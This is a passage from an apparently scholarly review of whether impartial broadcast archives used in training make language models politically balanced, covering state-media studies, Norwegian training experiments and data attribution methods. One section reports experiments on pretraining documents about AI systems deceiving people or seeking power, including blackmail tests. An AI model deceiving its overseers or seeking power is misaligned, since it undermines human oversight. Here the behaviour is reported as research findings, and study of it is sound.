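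Even after topic matching, the two sets of news differed in more than government direction. The topic categories, such as local politics or business and finance, were broad, so a scripted article about a party congress could share a category with an unscripted one about a city council. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in subject remain. Scripted articles also repeat official phrases, so training on them may expose a model to the same message more often than training on the same number of unscripted articles.

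A larger difficulty is that a script gives journalists a message to promote, whereas an impartiality code limits how far they can promote one. If 1,000 newspaper articles say that China is a democracy, a model can reduce its loss on all of them by learning that one claim. But if 1,000 BBC reports on subjects from boilers to abortion each include an opposing view, that view will be different in almost every report, so the model has no single claim to learn. It has to learn the more general pattern that a disputed claim needs an answer, and know enough about the subject to supply a good one.

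Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most if it produces a large amount of a particular kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is mostly used in one country. The BBC meets the first condition, but its impartiality rules do not give it a consistent set of political ideas to repeat, and English fits the third condition worse than any other language. A public broadcaster in Welsh or Icelandic would fit the conditions better.

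Some parts of balanced reporting in English are highly repetitive. Thousands of reports attribute a claim with "said", introduce the other side with "but", or note that a company declined to comment. If consistent wording makes text influential, a model might learn these outward signs of balance more readily than how to judge which opposing argument matters.

The measure would also have hidden any improvement in balance. Suppose a model praises the government on five policies and attacks it on five others. After training on a governed archive, it gives a fair account of all ten. Its answers are now less favourable on the five policies it used to praise and more favourable on the five it used to attack. The trained model therefore wins 50% of the comparisons with the original, as it would if the training had done nothing.

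Waight and colleagues also looked briefly at public health bodies, which are less political. They examined what models said about vaccination schedules, using 41 schedules from more than 59 countries, and concluded that these bodies can also influence models, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. This suggests that the effect is not limited to propaganda. But a vaccination schedule, like a script, gives everyone the same information, so the finding is better evidence that a model could learn settled facts from an archive than that it could learn to handle disputes.

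### Answers in the languages of 37 countries

If state media influence commercial models, the models' answers about a government should be more favourable in the language in which that government controls the news. Waight and colleagues first tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing each one's original language. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

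Larger models showed a bigger gap. A language model judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for its larger Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The researchers then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so that other countries' media would have less influence on the results. Each model answered about 134 questions on each country's institutions, leaders and political system, in both the national language and English. For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. For the countries with the freest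 media, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

This is a correlation, so it can't show that state media caused the difference. People who live under a repressive government may write more cautiously about it on their own websites, and the government may remove criticism that they publish. Models also write less well in some of these languages than in others. Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in the same languages. Those answers did not follow the same pattern, so the models were not just more positive in general when they wrote in Turkmen or Tajik. They rely on the Llama experiment to show that state media could produce such a difference, and on the commercial audits to show that the expected difference exists.

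The freest countries in the sample include Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, which all have well-established public broadcasters. But the study doesn't show that those broadcasters caused the result, because the researchers measured press freedom, which a country can have without any impartiality code. A free press may also be consistently hostile to its government. If a model's answer in Norwegian is no more favorable to Norway than its answer in English, both answers could be fair, or both could be one-sided in the same way.

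Most of these models are now old, but Messing, one of the co-authors, has since repeated the commercial audits on current ones. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers). Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed state-coordinated phrases much more often than the older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages.

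The pattern persisted in these reruns after two more years of development. But the reruns left out the training experiment, so the direct evidence that scripted news changes a model's answers still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Waight and colleagues also point out that they trained their models on the news at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence than it would earlier. A developer who mixed an archive into the trillions of tokens at the start might see a much smaller effect.

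### Norwegian newspapers and books

Norway has run the most careful experiment on what professionally edited text adds to a model. Publishers and other rights holders had asked the government for compensation for the use of their work in AI training, so the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much the material was worth. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the project, Mímir, which trained 17 models with seven billion parameters each.

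The material included text from NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, and TV 2, a commercial channel. The project obtained this text, along with material from two newspaper groups, under special agreements. The researchers do not report how much of the material came from the broadcasters, and they did not train a separate model on the broadcasters' text. Any effect of NRK's journalism therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the other material.

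They first trained a model on about 40 billion words that excluded the restricted books and newspapers. Starting from that model, they then trained for another 10,000 steps, or about 40 billion tokens, on different selections of the restricted text. They tested nine groups of skills and scored each out of 100. The table shows the scores for two groups and the total for all nine.

| Text added | Fairness and truthfulness | Norwegian language | Total |
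|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 38.3 | 414.0 |
| Newspapers | 48.0 | 58.2 | 440.4 |
| Non-fiction books | 56.5 | 52.5 | 427.4 |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 53.9 | 54.5 | 441.0 |
| Fiction books | 48.0 | 41.2 | 408.2 |

Training on newspapers made the model much better at Norwegian and raised its total score by about 6%, but lowered its score for fairness and truthfulness. Non-fiction books raised that score, and adding newspapers to the books lowered it again. These results suggest that edited news does not automatically improve a model's conduct. They contrast with the ABC's gains on TruthfulQA, but those came from training on machine-written reasoning problems, while the Norwegian models were trained on the newspapers themselves.

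The fairness and truthfulness score has little to do with balance. Half of it measures bias about characteristics such as race, religion, gender and occupation, and the other half comes from a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA. De la Rosa and colleagues did not test whether the models gave both sides of a political question. A model could learn to quote the opposition from newspapers and still do worse on stereotypes, for instance because newspapers write so much about crime.

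The differences may also be partly due to chance. The researchers trained only one model on each selection, so they could not measure how much the score varies between training runs. The model in the top row had less training than the others, so it is fairer to compare the newspaper model with the one trained on non-fiction books. Those two differ by 8.5 points, but the gap could reflect the age of the text or its subjects as much as the way editors worked.

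Fiction made the models' writing more varied but lowered the total slightly. The lower total gives developers another reason to leave out drama scripts when they train on a broadcaster's archive.

The starting point mattered more than the restricted text. When the researchers trained models from scratch, a larger dataset with the books and newspapers raised the total by 6.7%. When they started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the same dataset raised it by only 0.6%. The researchers suggest that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its training data already included similar material. Further training on nearly 5,000 Norwegian instructions also narrowed the gap between the models trained from scratch, from 28 points to 13.

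A developer who licensed the BBC's archive would probably add it to an existing model or to a very large collection of English text, so the Mistral result is more relevant. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Chinese experiment, in which a few million tokens visibly changed an existing model. The Norwegian tests mostly measured skills such as reading and translation, while the Chinese one measured a model's attitude to a government, which may be much easier to shift. Balance seems to involve both skills and attitudes, so an archive might quickly make a model sound measured about immigration without adding much to its knowledge of the subject.

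## Whether pretraining effects survive later training

Pretraining on an archive could make a base model sound measured about immigration and still make no difference to users, because they talk to an assistant that has gone through post-training. In the Chinese experiment, the effect of state media survived light post-training. Commercial assistants go through far more, including some that deals directly with political questions.

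Some researchers have compared the political content of training data with the finished models' answers. Others have added text to pretraining, given every model the same post-training, and checked whether the models still differed.

### The politics of six training sets

The fullest comparison is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, first posted in September 2025 and since revised. They studied three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because each had separate training data. They randomly sampled documents from six datasets and excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, which left about 1.4 million documents.

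Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was left-leaning or right-leaning, the researchers used the non-neutral label. They tested this method on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true share of left-leaning text may be higher than the table shows.

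| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late next-word training | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
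| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Ceron and colleagues discarded everything labelled neutral, including balanced political reports. A BBC article that fairly set out both sides of the boiler ban would have been excluded. The study therefore can't show how much balanced reporting the models learned from.

The researchers next scored the data and the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, the environment, and law and order. For the data, a language model classified each document as supporting or opposing a policy. The score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59.

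The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They gave each model every statement in six wordings with twelve instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A score near zero means the model switched between agreeing and disagreeing.

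The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset. It was at least 0.91 for every version of Olmo 3. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Each of these correlations is based on only eight data points, one for each issue. They suggest that the models tend to favour the policies their training documents favour, but the margins of error are wide. For Falcon 2, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98.

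A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model leans. Suppose the data scores 0.6 on the environment, 0.2 on welfare and −0.2 on restricting migration, and a model scores 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The correlation is 1, although the model leans half as far as the data.

The figure also can't link a model to its own training data, because the stances in the four pretraining datasets were very similar. If a model's correlation with one dataset is *a*, and that dataset's correlation with a second is *b*, the model's correlation with the second is at least *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). Falcon 2's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, and RefinedWeb's with Dolma 3 is 0.956, so Falcon 2's correlation with Dolma 3, which its developers did not use, must be at least 0.70.

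Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show causation. People who write web pages and people who write example answers may share political views, for instance, so a model could pick up those views from either group.

Most of the base models already leaned the same way as the finished assistants, which is some evidence that the leanings come from pretraining, but the base models' leanings were weak. The Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 base models had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Training on example answers strengthened Olmo 3's correlation with its data only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.96.

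People who credit post-training can point to the ratios in the table. Olmo 3's example answers include more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They take significantly stronger stances than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the preference data does so on three. But Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data lean in the same direction, so we can't tell from this model which would have more influence if they leaned in opposite directions.

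Developers had filtered the study's four pretraining datasets in different ways, yet all four leaned the same way on every issue and differed mainly in how strongly. This suggests that choosing better web pages may do little to change a model's political lean. It is weaker evidence about archives whose editors applied an impartiality code, because none of the developers had selected text on that basis.

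### Text about AI, before and after post-training

Experiments can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training more clearly. In the most useful one, Tice and colleagues added text about AI systems to the pretraining of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The earlier results came from base models, which have had only pretraining. The researchers then trained every model on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference learning.

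The table shows how often each model chose the bad action when a prompt identified it as an AI. "Throughout" means the added documents made up about 1% of the text at every stage before post-training, 5.5 billion tokens in total. "At the end" means the model was trained on only 500 million tokens of them, just before post-training.

| Text added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
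| AI behaving well, throughout | 9% | 12% |
| AI behaving well, at the end | 1% | 14% |
| AI behaving badly, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| AI behaving badly, at the end | 74% | 48% |

Most of the benefit of the good examples survived later training. The gap between the first two models narrowed only from 36 points to 29. Placing the documents at the end worked almost as well with less than a tenth of the tokens, which would suit a developer with a small archive.

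More surprisingly, the model trained on the bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If political text had a similar effect, a base model's answers would be a poor guide to the assistant's, and an archive full of one-sided interviews might even help a developer train a balanced assistant.

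The post-training in this experiment had little to do with the behaviour being tested, which was AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, so little of the post-training competed with the good examples. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning, which leading developers now rely on heavily.

In the same experiment, the added text also changed some of the base models' scores on a test of traits such as narcissism, but post-training removed most of that difference. The researchers also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. Even before post-training, these stories improved the models' choices far less than the documents about AI systems facing dilemmas like those used to test these choices.

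### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in a more realistic setting. Midtraining is a late stage of next-word training, between the main pretraining and post-training. The researchers took a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good examples from Tice and colleagues, a second on the same number of tokens of the bad examples, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on example answers and with reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

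On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first experiment. On more realistic tests, they did not keep that order. There were seven chat tests, including one of deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and the two models with extra training scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad examples did better on questions about human well-being. On tests where the models carried out tasks as agents, all three had similar averages.

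This is a partial replication, because the effect appeared where the questions resembled the training documents and largely vanished elsewhere. It still weakens the case for pretraining on broadcasters' archives. Nothing in the later training opposed the good examples, yet many hours of mathematics and coding were apparently enough to remove most of their effect.

Models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the untouched copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. By the same reasoning, a model might gain as much from partisan articles about immigration as from the BBC's, because either would make it more familiar with the arguments.

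### Other dispositions that lasted or faded

Minder and colleagues had more success inserting comments into documents from the start of pretraining. In their larger experiment, they trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, models trained on the comments throughout made better choices than models trained on them only at the end. The advantage was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller experiment. The models trained on the comments throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others put learning and creativity first.

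However, the researchers wrote the post-training answers to match the commenter's character. Adding the comments at the end was enough to make the model resist users who try to trick it into giving harmful answers. The best time to add text may therefore depend on the disposition.

A contested moral view was easier to train away. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained both models on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals. The original comparison was uneven because the documents contained 5.1 million tokens and the answers only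 0.2 million. The fading is still striking because commercial developers typically train on far more than 5,000 examples.

In their trading-ship experiment, Baines and colleagues tested later examples that conflicted with the earlier training. Besides the model that followed a charter of rules, they trained another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. This model chose the most profitable option 92% of the time after neutral examples, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. A small share of conflicting examples could therefore weaken either motive.

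Another experiment used a different model and replaced the example decisions with reinforcement learning on neutral cases. Reading about the charter had raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points with example decisions, but raised it by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable option anyway.

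Other evidence suggests that pretraining effects can last. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in new situations, and the improvement survived reinforcement learning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two other studies as evidence that behaviours from pretraining are hard to remove later. The fading is consistent with these results if behaviours last when post-training supports them or doesn't target them, and weaken when it works against them. The animal experiment fits this explanation badly, because the effect faded even though the later examples were unrelated to it.

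### When post-training deals with the same opinions

None of these experiments involved party politics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another. They first trained eleven copies of Llama on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Afterward, some copies gave the Democratic answer almost every time and others almost never did. The researchers then trained each copy again on new mixtures.

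A second round of example answers, split about evenly between the parties, brought every copy back to siding with each party about half the time. Preference learning on an even split left the copies' leanings almost unchanged. A strongly partisan copy returned to the middle only when the preference data clearly favoured the other party. Some combinations that included reinforcement learning could not bring a copy back to the middle with any mixture of data.

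The researchers had created these leanings with example answers, not with pretraining, so the result applies to an archive only by analogy. It suggests that whether a leaning lasts depends on the type of post-training. A developer who trains on many balanced example answers might remove a leaning that came from BBC text, while one who relies on preference learning might leave most of it in place.

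Liu and colleagues also found that, on questions the training covered, models whose examples favoured one party sided with that party even more often than the examples did. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect. An assistant could therefore acquire a noticeable lean from a modest imbalance in its example answers, even if its pretraining text was balanced.

### Which kind of disposition a balance norm resembles

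The dispositions that lasted best came from documents closely related to the later test, and post-training either reinforced them or did not address them. A balance norm learned from an archive would usually lack both advantages. The archived reports show journalists at work rather than an AI answering a user, and post-training almost inevitably addresses balance, because every example answer to a political question is either balanced or one-sided.

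Even a few one-sided examples might matter. About 2.6% of Olmo 3's example answers leaned left or right, close to the 2% that overturned the trading-ship charter. The comparison is loose because the charter examples all concerned one narrow task, and a left-leaning document is not always a one-sided answer to a contested question. Still, a developer who wanted to keep an archive's balance would have reason to check the example answers for political lean first.

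The archive might do more good where post-training is incomplete. In another test, Baines and colleagues used examples of only five of the charter's seven rules in two models' later training. Earlier training on text about the charter raised compliance with the two omitted rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in the other. A developer might train an assistant to be even-handed about abortion and immigration but include no examples about gas boilers. The archive could then help the assistant be even-handed about the boiler ban too, though the charter results suggest it would do so unreliably.

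Later training may remove the balance that a model learned from a broadcaster's archive but leave the broadcaster's viewpoint, especially if that viewpoint consists of omissions. Post-training on matching requests from supporters and opponents of the boiler ban, for example, would teach the model to treat those two sides equally, but it would not add the third view, that the state should pay. No experiment has directly tested whether the viewpoint outlasts the balance.

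### How later training could hide an archive's effect

Anthropic and OpenAI now train their assistants directly to be even-handed. If two assistants each score about 98% on a test of even-handedness, and only one developer used a broadcaster's archive, the tie has at least two explanations. The archive may have had no effect, or it may have made the base model more balanced before post-training brought both assistants up to the same level.

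In the earlier worked example, strong reinforcement learning cut the difference between two models from 20 percentage points to about two. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 85 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference, and about 880 to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

Pretraining effects that later training has hidden can come back. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models given further training drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining. A company that adapts an open assistant to answer customers' questions might unknowingly undo some of its training in even-handedness. Whether the assistant then gave one-sided answers about immigration could depend partly on the text used to pretrain its base model.

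Developers also train new models on existing models' answers, which makes the source of an assistant's balance even harder to trace. Liu and colleagues found that political preferences passed from one model to another in this way even when the training set contained no explicit opinion questions. An assistant could therefore gain or lose a political lean through a model whose training data its developer has never seen.

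## How the question could be tested directly

Researchers could look for the effect of a broadcaster's archive in two ways. *Data attribution* estimates which training documents led a model to give a particular answer. An *ablation* compares otherwise identical models trained with and without the archive. Attribution works on models that already exist, but it is much better at tracing facts and phrases than at tracing a habit learned from millions of reports.

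### Influence functions

Removing one document and training the model again would show what that document contributed, but nobody can afford a training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training document *d* on a query *q* as

I(*d*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

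- *q* is the answer under investigation, such as a reply on immigration that includes the opposition's view.
- L is the loss that training reduces.
- ∇L, the gradient, is a list of numbers, one per parameter. Each number shows how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table that shows how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the training data largely fixes.
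- The symbol ᵀ means that the two lists are combined by multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

In a toy model with two parameters, the query's gradient is (0.4, 0.2), and *H*⁻¹ divides the first entry of a document's gradient by 4 and the second by 0.5.

| Training document | Gradient | Score without *H* | Score with *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC report on immigration | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 |
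| Recipe | (0.6, −0.1) | 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 |

Comparing gradients alone would give the recipe a higher score than the report. Including the Hessian reverses the ranking, because the recipe mainly affects a parameter that other documents already determine. If the model had 1,000 training documents, removing the report would raise the loss on the query by about 0.17 ÷ 1,000, which would lower a reply's probability from 25% to 24.996%.

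The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the real effect of removing one document depends heavily on chance differences between training runs.

### Gradients and text matching at full scale

The full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is far too large to compute, so practical methods simplify it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. The researchers applied it to a model with eight billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training text, and the stored gradients filled 87 terabytes.

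Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar placed a supporting passage among its top ten for 51.5% of the facts in their test, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But when they gave the model one more training step on the top passages, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for the keyword search's. The passages that most affect an answer are often not the ones that state it. For example, when the model answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a political scientist with the same first name.

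A newer method, MAGIC, works backwards through the whole training run. It predicts the effects of removing training documents almost perfectly, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), and takes about as much computation as the training itself. It needs a detailed record of the run, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model.

A simpler method is to match text. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) sorted 4.6 trillion tokens in advance, so a search takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A judge model rated the top document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. The developers warn that a match does not show that a document caused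 the answer.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names in it. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source highly. A model that has learned from BBC reports to add the opposition's case will do so in new sentences about new subjects, leaving little to match. The phrases it shares with the archive, such as "critics say", are so common that OLMoTrace would probably discard them.

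### Why a balance norm is hard to trace

Sindlinger and colleagues checked attribution methods against known answers. They trained small models with and without the sentences they could find that had a certain grammatical pattern, then tested whether the methods picked out those sentences as influential. For one pattern ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained it. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the best figure on the largest model was 30%, and for facts it was 35%.

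Their test needs a property that specific training examples have, and balance is a poor fit. A sentence reporting Labour's reply to a minister adds balance only because it answers the minister's claim, which may be in another article.

Spreading a lesson over more documents also makes it harder to trace, and an archive would spread its lesson about balance over hundreds of thousands of reports. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%.

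Part of the difficulty comes from the loss. The gradient for each token includes a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. If a model gives "but" a 95% probability after a minister's claim, this factor is only 0.05, so a convention produces a smaller gradient once the model has learned it well. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. This helps when a few words state a fact, but fair treatment of an argument may take several paragraphs.

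Toxicity is a closer comparison, because many documents contribute to it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) scored a billion tokens of web text for their influence on toxic output, removed the top-scoring documents and retrained a small model. Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring single tokens and penalising the worst 2% worked much better. That option is less useful for balance, which, unlike toxicity, is hardly a property of single words.

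Adding up the documents' scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the sum is not the effect of the group, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. If a model learns the same habit from 1,000 BBC reports, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the other 999 remain. All 1,000 scores can therefore be near zero even when the reports together have a large effect. Matlin and colleagues also distinguish evidence that data contributed to a model in the past from evidence that adding it would help in future. The second kind requires a controlled comparison.

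### Studies that trace opinions and values

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced a general trait, such as being "evil", instead of a single answer. They replaced the query in the formula with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. They then fine-tuned models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, including a set of extreme opinions. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining weakened the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. A researcher might find a similar direction for presenting both sides. However, the experiments covered only fine-tuning, and harmful examples made up half of each mixture.

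*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace both the style and the facts in a model's output to its training data. This might identify the source of a BBC-like tone, though not necessarily of balance.

The study that comes closest to measuring an archive's influence used Wikipedia. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) collected 118 passages that animal-welfare campaigners had added to articles and mixed them with 118 random Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the mixture five times, in different orders, and used MAGIC to rank the passages by influence. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the campaigners in all five runs. For general questions about the same companies and people,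 four to six of the ten did, which is about what chance would give.

One of the three researchers belongs to the campaign group, and the comparison made a large effect more likely. The random passages were not about animal welfare, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the campaigners' viewpoint or their subject mattered. BBC reports on immigration would also outrank random web pages on questions about immigration, whether or not the reports were impartial. The study measured how well the model predicted text, not what it told users.

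In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) gave up tracing single documents because chance variation obscured the differences between closely matched passages. Instead, they wrote pairs of passages that differed in one feature, such as whether a claim was hedged, and fine-tuned separate copies of a model on each version. Confident wording strengthened the model's preference for pro-animal answers, while hedged wording weakened it. The effect of hedging also appeared in a larger model. A broadcaster's cautious verbs might likewise weaken a model's existing lean without teaching it to present the other side.

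### Five sets of training text

A trial of an archive could use the same approach on a larger scale. Olmo 3 is a good starting point. Of the three models that *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined, it was the only one with both intermediate versions and post-training data available. Researchers could take the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of its main pretraining and train copies of it on 5 billion more tokens each. For every copy, 4.5 billion tokens would be the same ordinary text, and the other 500 million would come from one of five sources.

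| Added text | Contents | What a comparison with the archive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Governed archive | A broadcaster's news reports | |
| Partisan newspapers | Reports of the same events, half from left-leaning papers and half from right-leaning ones | Whether impartial reports do more than a mixture of one-sided ones |
| One-sided archive | The broadcaster's reports without the opposing views | Whether the opposing views cause the effect |
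| Random web text | Pages chosen at random | Whether the archive does more than any extra training |
| Editorial code | The code, rulings under it and explanations of both | Whether examples teach more than rules |

The one-sided archive needs the most care. If an editing program always cut the opposition's case, the model could learn to favour the government, so the program should choose at random which side to cut from each report. Cutting also shortens reports and leaves awkward joins, so the same program should cut an equal amount of background material from the full archive. Each archive should include enough reports to reach 500 million tokens.

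An editorial code is far shorter than 500 million tokens, so a language model would have to write most of the explanations, in varied wording and without sample news reports. If the set included sample reports, a model trained on it would also learn from examples.

Every copy would then go through identical post-training, ideally in two separate runs, one with Olmo 3's published examples and one with extra examples that reward even-handed answers. Testing the copies before and after each run would show whether the archive had no effect or post-training had hidden one.

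The tests should cover contested and settled questions, with separate scores for lean, refusals and missing views. Some subjects should be absent from all five sets, to check that what a model learns from subjects such as immigration carries over to others. The starting model also needs room to improve. The two models that Brazilek and Dunn used already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of 50 questions before any fine-tuning, so that count could barely rise.

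### Matching reports of the same event

The newspaper set is useful only if it covers the same events as the archive. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, built a method for this in order to train a model to recognise ideology in text. They scored each pair of articles as

similarity = 0.4 × word similarity + 0.6 × name similarity

Word similarity compares the articles' vocabulary, with more weight on rarer words. Name similarity measures how much the people, places and organisations they mention overlap. For each article, the program searched other outlets' articles published within three days of it. It kept each outlet's best match if that match scored at least 0.23.

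For example, if a BBC report and a newspaper article on a boiler ban score 0.35 for words and 0.25 for names, their similarity is 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29, so they match. A newspaper article about heating bills might score 0.30 and 0.10, which gives 0.18, so it would not match.

The method produced 1,060,512 groups, with an average of 4.29 articles each, from about 2.3 million political articles published by 11 American outlets. On articles that people had matched by hand, it scored 0.612 on a measure that gives 1 when the right match comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on. It makes many mistakes, so researchers would have to check a sample. They would also need to set new weights for Britain, where nearly every political report names the same few parties and ministers.

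Matching removes differences in story selection, one of the things critics of broadcasters care about most. If the BBC ignored a protest that a newspaper covered, neither matched set would include the protest. Training another copy of the model on an unmatched sample of the archive would show whether story selection adds to the effect.

### Broadcasters against newspapers, and before against after 1987

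Britain is a natural place to run the test, because its broadcasters and newspapers cover the same politics but only the broadcasters must be impartial. Researchers should compare broadcasters' web articles with newspapers' web articles, since a radio transcript differs from a newspaper report in much more than its balance. They should also leave out newspapers' opinion columns, or the trial will mostly compare news with comment. The BBC largely regulated its own web archive, so a good second test would use transcripts from commercial channels, which are subject to Ofcom's rules.

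The United States ended the fairness doctrine in 1987, so researchers could compare a model trained on broadcasts from 1980 to 1986 with one trained on broadcasts from 1988 to 1994. Both sets should come from the same programmes, because political talk radio grew quickly after 1987 and including it would change the genre along with the rule.

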